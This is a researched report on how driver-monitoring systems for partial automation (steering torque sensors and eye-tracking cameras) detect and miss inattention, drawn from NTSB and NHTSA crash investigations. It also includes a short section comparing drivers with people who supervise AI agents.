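# Detecting and deterring misuse of partial automation: driver monitoring and its lessons for AI agents

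## Partial automation and why people stop supervising it

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed at the same time, while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Examples include Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise. All of them depend on supervision, but many drivers pick up a phone, let their thoughts drift, or switch the system on where it was not meant to be used. Carmakers have responded with sensors, warnings and restrictions. Developers of AI agents, software that carries out tasks on a person's behalf, now face a similar problem.

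### What the car does and what the driver keeps

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the usual six-level scale for driving automation. *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 studies from Britain's Department for Transport, describes the levels. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. At Level 1 the car controls either steering or speed. At Level 2 it controls both at once, but the driver must stay engaged throughout. A Level 3 system does all the driving under certain conditions but needs a driver ready to step in. A Level 4 system needs nobody to step in while it stays within a specific environment, and a Level 5 system would drive under all conditions.

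In partial automation (Level 2), the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch for hazards, respond to them, and notice when the automation has failed or met something it cannot deal with. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one such limit in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E. Above 65 mph, the car's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this because signs and overpasses can look like stopped cars, and braking hard for an overpass endangers the traffic behind. Drivers are therefore largely responsible for avoiding stopped cars at those speeds, but the owner's manual does not specifically mention the 65 mph cutoff.

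*Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the SAE standard, defines roles by the design of the system rather than by what people actually do. A driver who stops watching the road with cruise control on therefore still has the role of driver and the responsibility that comes with it.

Each system also has an operational design domain, or ODD, which is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, such as road type, speed and weather. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, gives the examples of a feature for freeway traffic jams and a feature for a particular neighborhood in good weather. A single car can have several features with different domains. Ford allows the hands-free mode of BlueCruise only on certain mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps, but does not restrict the hands-on mode by road type.

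### How supervision fails

Misuse means using automation without the supervision it needs or outside the conditions it was designed for, whether the driver does so on purpose or gradually, without meaning to. These are different failures, and a device that catches one may do nothing about another.

One reason people stop supervising partial automation is that their minds wander, which they do not choose. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, describe highway driving with partial automation as a state of cognitive underload, in which a monotonous setting requires little of drivers and their ability to respond to threats declines. This can happen even while their eyes stay on the road. Threatening a penalty is unlikely to help much, because drivers have not noticed that anything is wrong. Giving them breaks or a real part in the driving looks more promising.

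Phone use differs from drifting attention because drivers choose it. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* makes the same distinction between secondary tasks and unintentional drifting. The Department for Transport's review links phone use to overreliance, in which drivers trust automation beyond its real ability and so fail to monitor it. Because drivers choose whether to text, detection and deterrence can influence their behavior.

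Some drivers also use partial automation outside its design domain, on a road or at a speed the system cannot handle. Attention monitoring doesn't fix this, because the driver may already be watching the road. Either the car has to detect where it is and keep the system from engaging, or the driver has to know the limits and respect them.

Confusion over which mode is active makes all of this worse. The British review found that drivers of Level 2 cars were often unsure how much control they had and when to step in. For example, if a driver using hands-free BlueCruise presses the accelerator and passes 80 mph, the system automatically switches to the mode that requires hands on the wheel, and the instrument panel shows a different icon. A driver who misses the icon will wrongly think hands-free driving is still allowed. Clearer displays are the obvious remedy for this confusion, but they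 would do little to stop drivers from texting.

Real crashes mix these failures. The NTSB attributed one fatal collision in 2024 to alcohol, probable phone use, overreliance and speeding together.

### Why watching is hard

Research on watching for rare events suggests that inattentive drivers are not simply careless. It began during the Second World War with British airborne radar observers, who had every reason to try hard as they searched for German submarines over the Bay of Biscay. The longer they had been on watch, the more submarine blips they missed. The Royal Air Force asked N. H. Mackworth to investigate, and he built a laboratory version of the task, the Clock Test, in which people watched a clock-like display for an occasional double step.

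According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, accuracy fell by about 10 percent after 30 minutes and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Many later experiments reproduced it, and at least half of the total decline typically occurs within the first 15 minutes.

Mackworth also tested remedies for the decline in vigilance. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. This suggests that the owner's manual, which mostly urges drivers to pay attention, may do little to keep them attentive.

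Researchers still disagree about what exactly declines. Signal detection theory, the standard framework, allows two explanations for a missed signal. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart signals and background lie for the observer, in units of standard deviation. The criterion is how strong an impression has to be before the observer reports a signal. A person whose d′ falls has become worse at telling signals from background, while one whose criterion rises can still tell them apart but has become reluctant to report anything, perhaps after learning how rare signals are. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory found a rising criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found falling sensitivity. The 2025 review also gives weight to a simpler possibility, that people stop attending to the display for stretches of the watch. The distinction matters for cars because a camera can detect a driver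 looking away but can't directly measure the driver's criterion.

It is unclear how far these laboratory results apply to driving. The classic curves come from tasks with about 30 signals an hour, while a driver with a good system may go weeks without needing to intervene. Rarer signals generally make detection worse, so the laboratory figures could well be optimistic. But driving is also more varied than watching a dial. The British review found lower attention and vigilance with Level 2 systems than in manual driving, but mixed results on workload and engagement.

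The best-known account of the problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the human, who usually has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without practice, and taking over requires more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong. People who only monitor also lose track of the current situation. Plant operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking control, whereas a driver may have only a few seconds.

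Bainbridge also held that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, and called monitoring for unlikely faults "humanly impossible." Mackworth found a milder effect, since most signals are still detected after a 10 percent drop, but the practical conclusion may not differ much for a task where one miss can kill. Managers traditionally tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down instrument readings, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

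Boredom only partly explains why people stop supervising automation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, for some participants and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the system's failures than those with alternating reliability. When monitoring was their only task, participants did it very well regardless of the system's reliability. This kind of complacency therefore seems to depend on having something else to do. Automation in a car removes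 most of the driver's competing work, but using a phone adds some back.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted people's relations with automation into four kinds. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse, in their narrower sense, is overreliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that could help, commonly because of false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the people who must work with it, leaving them whatever tasks were not automated. They argued that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so the people who designed the driver's job bear some of the responsibility for an inattentive driver. Disuse can also undermine attention monitors, because drivers who get warnings while paying attention have a reason to ignore them.

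### Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel, and a crash

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested whether reminders and instructions could keep drivers ready. The study used a Volvo XC90 on a test track near Gothenburg, with a safety driver in the back seat helping to simulate highly reliable automation. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) later analyzed 76 of the drivers in more detail.

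Each driver supervised the car for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. Thirty drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel and 46 did not have to. The experimenters told them beforehand that the system had limits, including with objects in the lane, and that they must step in. Drivers who looked away too long or too often received reminders. The experimenters then tested the drivers with a stationary object, either a balloon car or a garbage bag. It was briefly visible from about 200 meters away before the lead vehicle hid it again. The lead vehicle then suddenly changed lanes, exposing the object about 60 meters, or roughly three seconds, ahead. The test car did not brake or give a warning.

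Twenty-one of the 76 drivers, or 28 percent, hit the object while looking at it. The reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, as intended. Crash rates were similar with and without the hands-on rule, and the rule did not make drivers respond earlier. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, and 95 percent of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

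The trust result calls for caution because drivers rated their trust after the event, and those who had just hit the balloon car may have described their earlier trust differently from those who had just steered around it. About 70 percent of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour, so tracking gaze over a long period may reveal something that a snapshot of the final seconds does not. Still, the study is evidence against relying on any safeguard that treats hands on the wheel and eyes on the road as equivalent to readiness.

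### The parts of a safeguard

A complete safeguard against misuse has five parts, and BlueCruise as the NTSB describes it contains at least some version of each.

Monitoring starts with a signal that a sensor can measure. The Ford measures force on the steering wheel and uses a camera to track the driver's head and eyes. Both are proxy signals, meaning they stand in for attention, which no sensor measures directly. Bainbridge's operators also produced a proxy signal when they copied down numbers.

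A rule then turns the signal into a judgment about attention. The Ford system counts a driver as distracted after more than 5 continuous seconds of looking away from the road. In hands-required mode, the first visual alert comes after 15 seconds without detectable force on the wheel. The sensor and the rule deserve separate scrutiny, because a monitor with a good sensor still works badly if its rule is bad.

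The response to an inattentive driver is usually an escalation, a timed series of increasingly strong measures that begins with a visual warning. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group that sees no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer, wants the series to end with the car slowing to a stop if the driver never responds. Some systems add a lockout, which disables the automation for the rest of the trip or longer.

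Limits on where and how fast the system can run apply whether or not the driver is paying attention. Ford's hands-free mode, for example, works only on mapped highways and at speeds up to 80 mph.

The last part is a record of what the driver and the system were doing. In the Ford cars that the NTSB examined, no data source captured whether the speed-limit assistant was on or what speed limit the car had detected. After a crash, investigators need such details to work out which of the other parts failed, and engineers need them to fix it.

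### Why AI agents belong in the comparison

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. It can browse the web, send email, edit files or run commands, often in long sequences. Many agents pause before certain actions and show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve the step. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that Bainbridge's irony applies here, because users must pursue their own goals while supervising the agent, and after many prompts they stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adds that a user can keep reviewing and approving actions while paying only superficial attention, much like a driver who holds the wheel and still hits the balloon car. Drivers, however, tend to have too little to watch, whereas an agent can produce far more text and activity than its user can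 read. An agent can also often wait for an answer, which a car at highway speed cannot. Bainbridge advised automatically shutting down processes that are simple and cheap to stop, and developers of agents can follow that advice far more often than carmakers can.

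## Steering-wheel torque sensors

Many carmakers monitor drivers with a sensor the car already has. Electric power steering measures the torque, or turning force, that the driver applies to the wheel, so that its motor can add the right amount of help. The same sensor gives a rough indication of whether anyone is holding the wheel, at almost no extra cost.

### How twist becomes "hands on"

The sensor contains a torsion bar, a springy metal rod that connects the steering wheel to the rest of the steering system and twists slightly when the driver turns the wheel. *Hands On/Off Detection Based on EPS Sensors* (Moreillon, Tamura and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the steering manufacturer JTEKT, gives the torque in the bar as T_bar = k(θ_wheel − θ_lower), where k is the bar's stiffness and θ_wheel and θ_lower are the angles of the steering wheel and the bar's lower end.

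A steering-wheel torque sensor works well in a parked car. Its signal stays near zero when nobody touches the wheel and moves away from zero when someone holds it, because people cannot hold a wheel without applying some force. When the car is moving, the wheel's inertia can also twist the torsion bar. The measured torque is T_bar = T_driver − Jα, where J is the wheel's inertia and α is its angular acceleration. A bump in the road or a correction by the steering motor makes α large, so the bar twists even when T_driver is zero. These disturbances were larger than the driver's torque on cobblestones, and also on smooth asphalt when the car steered itself from side to side.

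The JTEKT engineers deal with this in three steps. Software first combines the torsion bar's signal with the steering motor's angle sensor to estimate the driver's torque without the effect of the wheel's inertia. It then compares the estimate with a threshold set above the estimate's likely error. A timer starts whenever the torque drops below the threshold, and the system switches to "hands off" only if the timer runs out. Without the timer, the system would register "hands off" each time the torque passed through zero as a driver steered gently from left to right.

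In tests at 20 km/h, the system detected hands on the wheel within a tenth of a second and their absence in less than two seconds, with no errors in the two situations the paper presents. These tests were fairly easy, though. The driver simply alternated between gripping the wheel and letting go, and the engineers defined "hands on" as a grip firm enough to transmit steering, which excludes resting two fingers on the rim.

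The torque threshold is also a compromise, because raising it makes the system less likely to mistake the effects of a rough road for hands on the wheel but more likely to miss a light touch. *Development and Validation of Hands-off Detection Function for Steering Wheel* (2025) describes traditional torque-based detection as "less accurate" and proposes adjusting the threshold to the estimated road condition. Engineers have also tried having the motor nudge the wheel to check whether it responds as if held, but drivers can feel the nudges and tend to dislike them.

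A system that detects when the driver's hands are off the wheel also needs a set time to wait before warning the driver. In hands-required mode, Ford's system waits 15 seconds, the longest delay a UN steering regulation allows before the first warning in cars with lane-keeping assistance. At 70 mph, a car covers more than a quarter of a mile in that time. Ford's hands-free mode requires torque only when the driver switches it on.

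A driver who responds promptly to such an alert may still be inattentive minutes later. A Ford driver who hit a stationary car in San Antonio in 2024 had received two hands-on-wheel alerts earlier in the trip, when the car switched from hands-free to hands-required mode. According to the NTSB, the system detected his torque on the wheel within two seconds both times. More than five minutes later, with the car back in hands-free mode, he spent most of the last five seconds before the crash looking at the central screen.

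### Wheels that sense touch

A capacitive steering wheel detects contact instead of force. *Hands-on detection for steering wheels with neural networks* (2023) describes a sensor mat wrapped around the core of the wheel. The mat acts as one plate of a capacitor with no opposite plate, so its electric field spreads into the surroundings, and a hand that enters the field raises the capacitance.

The mat is part of a circuit that oscillates at a frequency f = 1/(2π√(LC)), where L is the inductance of a coil and C is the circuit's total capacitance. A hand on the wheel increases C, which lowers f, and the electronics detect the drop.

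A capacitive wheel can detect a relaxed hand that applies no torque. Kudale and Zhou (2026), in *Concepts for Steering Wheel Hands-off-detection*, a master's thesis written with Volvo Cars, describe capacitive sensing as widely adopted but say that gloves, moisture, temperature, metal objects and hand position can interfere with it. In *Steering wheel grip sensor*, a page from an owner's manual, Kia warns drivers not to modify the wheel cover or let the wheel touch laptops or metal objects. Sensitivity is also hard to set. Moreillon and colleagues point out that the sensor requires several fingers on the wheel if the setting is too low, and counts a hand that is only close to the wheel if it is too high.

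They also argue that torque is better evidence of control because it reflects steering rather than contact. JTEKT has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the argument has some merit, since a sleeping driver's hand could trigger a touch sensor. Neither type of sensor can detect where the driver is looking.

### Twenty-five seconds in 37 minutes

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under a semitrailer turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. It was the first fatal crash involving partial automation that the NTSB investigated. The weather was clear and the road straight, and investigators concluded that either driver could have seen the other in time to prevent the collision. Autopilot did not detect the truck, and neither the car nor its driver braked.

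Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. It detected torque from the driver seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1 percent of the time it was active. The longest stretch without detected torque lasted nearly six minutes. The car displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times and followed this with a chime six times. It never reached the second, louder chime, evidently because the driver did just enough each time to end the warning.

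The car's software made it easy to drive with hands off the wheel. Above 45 mph, it waited one to five minutes before the first hands-off warning, depending on conditions such as whether there was a vehicle ahead. Below 45 mph, it gave no warning except on sufficiently sharp curves. The owner's manual told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. The driver's last recorded action, just under two minutes before the crash, was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph.

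The 25 seconds are how long the system detected torque, which is not quite the same as how long his hands were on the wheel. The NTSB noted that the weight of the hands is enough to register, but this depends on where they are. A hand hanging from the side of the rim applies torque, while a hand at the bottom pulls straight down and applies very little. If the hand rests on the driver's knee, the wheel may carry almost none of its weight.

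A Tesla driver who hit a parked fire truck in Culver City, California, in January 2018 told investigators that he had kept touching the wheel while his hand rested on his knee. According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, the system detected his hands for only 78 seconds of 29 minutes on Autopilot. His account may be wrong. He was also having coffee and a bagel, and a witness thought he was looking down at a phone or other device in his left hand. The torque data can't show whether he was touching the wheel, because a light touch and no touch can produce the same reading.

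The rule also made little use of the sensor. Any detected torque canceled the warnings and reset the count. In slow traffic (8 to 25 mph), the driver could go ten minutes without a warning. He had applied no detectable torque for the final 3 minutes and 41 seconds. Tesla later told Consumer Reports that it had since adjusted the intervals between warnings and the conditions that trigger them, and that its data showed that drivers using Autopilot were safer than those driving without assistance.

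The NTSB cites a study of everyday driving in which people using systems with torque monitoring received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at highway speed. Some drivers had presumably let go of the wheel, but others may have been holding it too lightly for the sensor to detect.

Treating a detected hand as proof that the driver is paying attention is more dangerous than missing a resting hand, which is mostly a nuisance. After the Williston crash, the NTSB concluded that torque was a "poor surrogate" for engagement, because driving is a visual task and a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. Even a perfect hand detector would not solve this problem. In the Volvo test-track experiment, drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed about as often as those who did not.

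In September 2017, the NTSB issued recommendation H-17-42, which asked Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo to "more effectively sense the driver's level of engagement" and to alert drivers who were not engaged. The NTSB could not require them to act. By August 2019, all except Tesla had replied, describing their existing systems and their efforts to keep drivers engaged. The NTSB's March 2026 report still lists the recommendation as open for all six companies. It rates five of their responses as acceptable and one, from a company it does not name, as unacceptable. Ford was not included because it did not yet make cars with partial automation in 2017.

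### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

Two crashes can show that a monitor can fail, but not whether the failure is unusual. Much broader evidence comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States. In its first Autopilot investigation, after Williston, NHTSA found no defect in the design of Tesla's crash-avoidance systems but reserved the right to take action later. It opened a further investigation after Teslas hit emergency vehicles, and in June 2022 expanded it into EA22-002, which covered about two million cars.

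NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. For the 446 crashes from early 2018 to August 2022, investigators examined detailed evidence such as onboard video, event data recorders and vehicle logs. For the other 510, which occurred over the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's descriptions and had video and logs for only some.

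According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the summary that closed the investigation, investigators set aside 489 of the 956 crashes because there was too little data, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated to the investigation. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Another 145 involved a loss of grip on wet or otherwise slippery roads, and in 111 the driver seemed to have switched off the automatic steering by accident.

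The frontal collisions bear most directly on attention. The detailed sample contained 143 of them, and for 109 the investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard before impact:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
| --- | --- |
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. NHTSA also examined drivers' reactions in 135 incidents. In 82 percent of these, the driver either never braked or braked less than a second before impact, and in 78 percent the driver either never steered or steered equally late. Thirteen of the 211 frontal collisions were fatal, killing 14 people.

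Some of these figures are less striking than they look. Drivers who brake in time usually have no crash to report, so crash data will include many late reactions. The investigators also had to judge afterwards when an attentive driver would have noticed the hazard. The review cannot be used to calculate a crash rate per mile. According to NHTSA, Tesla mostly received data on crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes. The missing crash data is also a reason for caution about Tesla's own safety comparisons.

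NHTSA's most important finding was that drivers crashed even though they had met Tesla's criteria for engagement. If a driver passes the car's attention check and then fails to react to something that has been in plain view for ten seconds, the check has failed to detect inattention. The crash data do not show how much of the blame belongs to torque sensing and how much to Tesla's long timers. A shorter timer would have detected some long lapses, but a driver could still have satisfied it by nudging the wheel more often. Tesla responded in December 2023 with Recall 23V-838, which changed the warnings and controls.

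### When holding the wheel switches off the steering

In many cars, steering torque also signals that the driver is taking over. Pulling firmly on the wheel is the natural way to do this, so the automation has to yield. In the Tesla system that NHTSA investigated, torque above a certain level cancelled Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, but left cruise control on. The car kept up its speed without following the lane, and a driver who had not noticed the change would expect it to keep steering.

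NHTSA classed 111 crashes as inadvertent override, meaning that drivers "may have" deactivated the steering without realizing it. Typically the car drifted out of its lane and ran off the road without hitting another vehicle first. Of the 55 such crashes in the detailed sample, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. None of the 111 was fatal. The classification involves some guesswork, because vehicle logs can record how hard drivers pulled on the wheel but not whether they meant to override the steering. NHTSA blamed a combination of disengaged drivers and the design of the system.

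Too little torque on the wheel triggers a warning and too much cancels the automated steering, but no display shows drivers where these limits are. The Culver City driver told the NTSB that Autopilot sometimes disengaged when he was holding the wheel, and that he would lightly touch the bottom of it. The NTSB's account does not link the two statements, but if a firm grip keeps switching off the steering, a driver has a reason to loosen it. A loose grip is harder to detect and leaves the driver less prepared to take over.

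A capacitive rim can reduce the conflict by detecting the driver's hands through touch, so the system can treat torque as a sign that the driver wants to steer. Carmakers can also let drivers correct the steering without canceling the automation. Other makers' systems in NHTSA's tests suspended lane centering while the driver steered and then resumed it automatically.

### Devices that fool the sensor

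Objects other than a driver's hand can also produce the signal that the monitor detects, and companies have sold accessories for this purpose. In June 2018, NHTSA sent a cease-and-desist letter to the seller of the Autopilot Buddy, a product marketed as a way to reduce Tesla's "nag." NHTSA's *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018) described the product's primary function as disabling the feature that warns drivers when it does not detect their hands on the wheel. The agency had authority over the product because such aftermarket devices count as motor vehicle equipment.

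Claims Journal's *Tesla Autopilot 'Nag Reduction Device' Targeted by U.S. Agency* (2018) reported that the letter gave the company until June 29 to certify that it had stopped marketing and distributing the device. The company was not affiliated with Tesla. Kia tells owners not to put accessories on the steering wheel rim because the grip sensor may then stop working properly. The IIHS now tests whether monitoring systems resist this kind of tampering.

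Defeat devices are a different problem from the inattention at Williston. Someone who buys one already understands the warnings and has paid to avoid them, so another reminder is unlikely to help. Action against sellers makes the devices harder to get but leaves the sensor just as easy to fool. The car is harder to fool when it also checks a second signal that the device cannot imitate. Ford's hands-required mode does this by monitoring the driver's gaze as well as torque, and the NTSB, although it criticized Ford, considered the combination better than torque alone.

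## Cameras that track the driver's eyes and head

Unlike a torque sensor, a camera can check where the driver is looking. Ford's BlueCruise depends on a camera in hands-free mode. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in that mode hit stationary vehicles eight days apart, killing three people. In both cars, the camera system rated the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds before the crash, although one driver was mostly looking at a screen and the other was probably looking at a phone. The cameras seem to have measured gaze direction fairly well, but the software made mistakes when it used that direction to judge attention.

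### From image to alert

Driver-monitoring cameras typically use near-infrared light, which people cannot see. Small infrared lamps light the driver's face, so the camera works at night without dazzling anyone. In the Mach-E, the camera sits on top of the steering column.

Software finds the face in each image and marks points on it, such as the corners of the eyes, the eyelids, the pupils and the tip of the nose. These points shift relative to one another as the head turns, so the software can fit them to a three-dimensional model of a face to estimate the head's pose, meaning how far it has turned, nodded and tilted. The pupil's position between the corners of the eye then shows how far the eye has turned within the head. Adding the two gives the direction of gaze. For example, a driver whose head points 10 degrees to the right and whose eyes have turned another 15 degrees is looking about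 25 degrees to the right.

The *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) from Euro NCAP, a European program that rates the safety of new cars, distinguishes two ways of looking away. In an "owl" movement, the driver mainly turns the head, while in a "lizard" movement, the eyes move and the face stays forward. A system that tracks only the head will miss lizard movements.

The software next extends the line of gaze until it meets a surface in a stored map of the cabin. Ford's map has zones for the windshield, instrument cluster, center screen, front side windows and footwells, among others. The system counts only gaze at the windshield as attentive, so it classifies a driver who checks traffic through a side window as looking away.

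A timer runs while the driver's gaze is outside the windshield zone. At 5 seconds, the Ford displays a warning and usually sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument cluster, where the warning appears, the chime comes only after another 3 seconds. According to the NTSB, a single look at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds resets the timer. Ford requires a longer look only in unusual cases, such as after an alert for looking at the floor.

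### How accurate the tracking is

The NTSB gives the Ford tracker's maximum error as 4.1 degrees. At a distance d, an angular error θ shifts the estimated point of gaze by d × tan θ. The lower edge of the windshield is about 36 inches from the driver's eyes, so the estimate there can be off by up to 2.6 inches. That is accurate enough to distinguish the windshield from the center screen, but less reliable near the border between two zones. At 200 feet, the estimate can be off by about 14 feet, which is more than the width of a highway lane. The tracker therefore can't distinguish a driver looking at a stopped car from one looking at a truck in the next lane.

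Tracking a driver's eyes is harder in everyday driving than in a parked car. Morando, Victor and Dozza (2019), in *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation*, used an eye tracker that proved robust on real roads, but they also developed a way to clean up its data afterward. A driver monitor can't rely on later cleanup because it has to assess the driver's attention in real time.

Euro NCAP lists the conditions a monitor must handle to score points. It must work from bright daylight (100,000 lux) down to near darkness (1 lux), and on drivers with face masks, long beards or glasses that let through more than 70 percent of the camera's light. It may stop working when the driver has sunglasses that let through less than 15 percent, a hat, hair over the eyes, thick eyelash makeup or a hand on top of the steering wheel, as long as the car notifies the driver within ten seconds. The percentages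 refer to the camera's own light, so sunglasses that look black to a person may be nearly clear to an infrared camera.

These are requirements rather than measurements. Carmakers supply much of the evidence in a dossier, and laboratories then check a sample of the claims. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), the test driver wears a randomly chosen accessory that may obstruct the camera's view. But the track tests avoid strong shadows and driving toward or away from direct sunlight, so they provide little evidence of how well a camera works when the sun is low.

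If dark glasses hide the driver's eyes, a monitor may still be able to follow the head, but it will miss lizard movements, in which the driver looks away by moving the eyes rather than the head. These seem to be more common than head turns. *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026), a summary by Seeing Machines, which makes these cameras, covers a distraction study in which twenty healthcare workers commuted in instrumented cars for about two weeks. They looked away with their eyes more often than with their heads.

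### San Antonio: five seconds of short glances

On the evening of February 24, 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10 at about 75 mph, with Ford's BlueCruise in hands-free mode. A Honda CR-V was stopped in his lane, and a driver farther ahead had already swerved around it. The road was straight and lit, and an attentive driver could have seen the Honda from 1,300 feet away, about 12 seconds before reaching it. The Ford hit the Honda without braking or steering and killed its driver. The NTSB could not establish why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol was probably almost four times the Texas legal limit for driving.

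The Ford's center screen was showing directions to a charging station. The driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

The monitoring system recorded his gaze five times a second for the last five seconds. The table shows what Ford's timer would have read at the end of each glance, counting from the start of the recording, and the total time he had spent looking away.

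| Seconds before impact | Gaze | Ford's timer (s) | Total off road (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Center screen | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0 | 1.4 |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Center screen | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0 | 3.0 |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Center screen | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0 | 4.0 |

The driver was looking at the screen for 4 of the 5 seconds, but the car gave no alert because the timer never got past 1.6 seconds. The first glance may have begun before the recording did, but it can't have reached the limit, because that would have triggered an alert. Each glance at the screen was also shorter than the 2 seconds that NHTSA recommends as a maximum for in-car displays, so the glances look acceptable when judged one at a time.

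The camera also saved one still image, from two seconds before impact, when the driver was looking at the screen. He faces forward in it, with his head turned slightly to the right. One eye looks closed and the other half open, perhaps because he was looking down. A system that tracked only his head might well have recorded him as looking at the road.

His glances at the road were probably too short to be useful. The NTSB cites laboratory work by Wolfe and colleagues, who found that people can spot a sudden hazard in less than half a second of road footage when half the clips contain one. Drivers on a quiet highway expect far fewer hazards. When Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe put hazards in only 1 percent of scenes, people missed 57 percent of the hazards.

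Drivers also respond more slowly to hazards after looking away for longer. Horrey and Wickens had people drive a simulator by hand and presented a hazard about 2.5 seconds from collision, just as they looked back at the road. After glances of under 1.1 seconds at an in-car display, drivers responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and crashed more often. A 0.2-second look at the road resets Ford's timer, but these results suggest that it restores much less of the driver's readiness to respond.

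### Adding up the glances

Ford's rule has a large loophole. A driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, look back at the road for 0.2 seconds and repeat this for the whole trip without getting an alert. The driver's eyes would be off the road 96 percent of the time.

Under Euro NCAP's rule for repeated short glances, the car should warn the driver when they have looked away for a total of 10 seconds within the last 30 seconds. A separate rule calls for a warning after any single glance away of 3 to 4 seconds.

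The accumulated total also needs a reset rule. The NTSB describes this as the driver looking ahead for 2 seconds. Euro NCAP's current protocol is less exact and ends the count once the driver has looked ahead long enough to "fully interpret the road situation." Each carmaker declares its own reset time for the test, and the test driver keeps each look at the road shorter than that, so how strict the rule is depends partly on the time the carmaker chooses. Euro NCAP also accepts other ways of detecting repeated glances.

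Even with a 2-second reset, a driver who repeatedly looks away for 2.9 seconds and then at the road for 2 seconds stays within both limits with their eyes off the road 59 percent of the time. That is still much better than 96 percent, and each look at the road lasts ten times as long as the one Ford accepts.

The exact threshold is partly a matter of judgment. Palao, in a conference paper on Euro NCAP's requirements, writes that the link with crash risk is best understood for single long glances, and that dividing attention between tasks raises the risk "at some point." A stricter rule also means more warnings, though perhaps not many. In the study of commuting healthcare workers, repeated glances met Euro NCAP's definition about once every five hours of driving, and single long glances slightly less than once an hour. Drivers using partial automation might well trigger more warnings.

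It is less clear whether the accumulated rule would have caught the San Antonio driver. The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, well over the limit. That figure adds the 4 seconds in the final recording to two earlier looks away, which triggered alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact. Each had lasted either 5 or 8 seconds when the alert sounded. But the first look began 34 or 37 seconds before impact, so only about a second of it falls within the last 30. The alerts and the recording therefore show 10 to 13 seconds off the road in that period, just enough to reach the limit, though he may also have looked away at times that weren't recorded.

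The missing data matter even more for the reset, because nothing shows where the driver was looking for most of the time between the two alerts, or between 8 and 5 seconds before impact. If he never looked ahead for 2 full seconds, the total would have reached 10 seconds by the second alert at the latest. If he did look ahead that long after the second alert, the total would have restarted and might have reached only 4 seconds by the crash. Euro NCAP's limit on single glances would have made more of a difference, because it would have triggered each warning at least a second earlier.

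An extra warning might not have saved anyone, though. The second alert sounded when the Honda was less than 900 feet ahead and already in view, but three seconds later the driver was again looking mostly at the screen.

### Philadelphia: a phone in the line of sight

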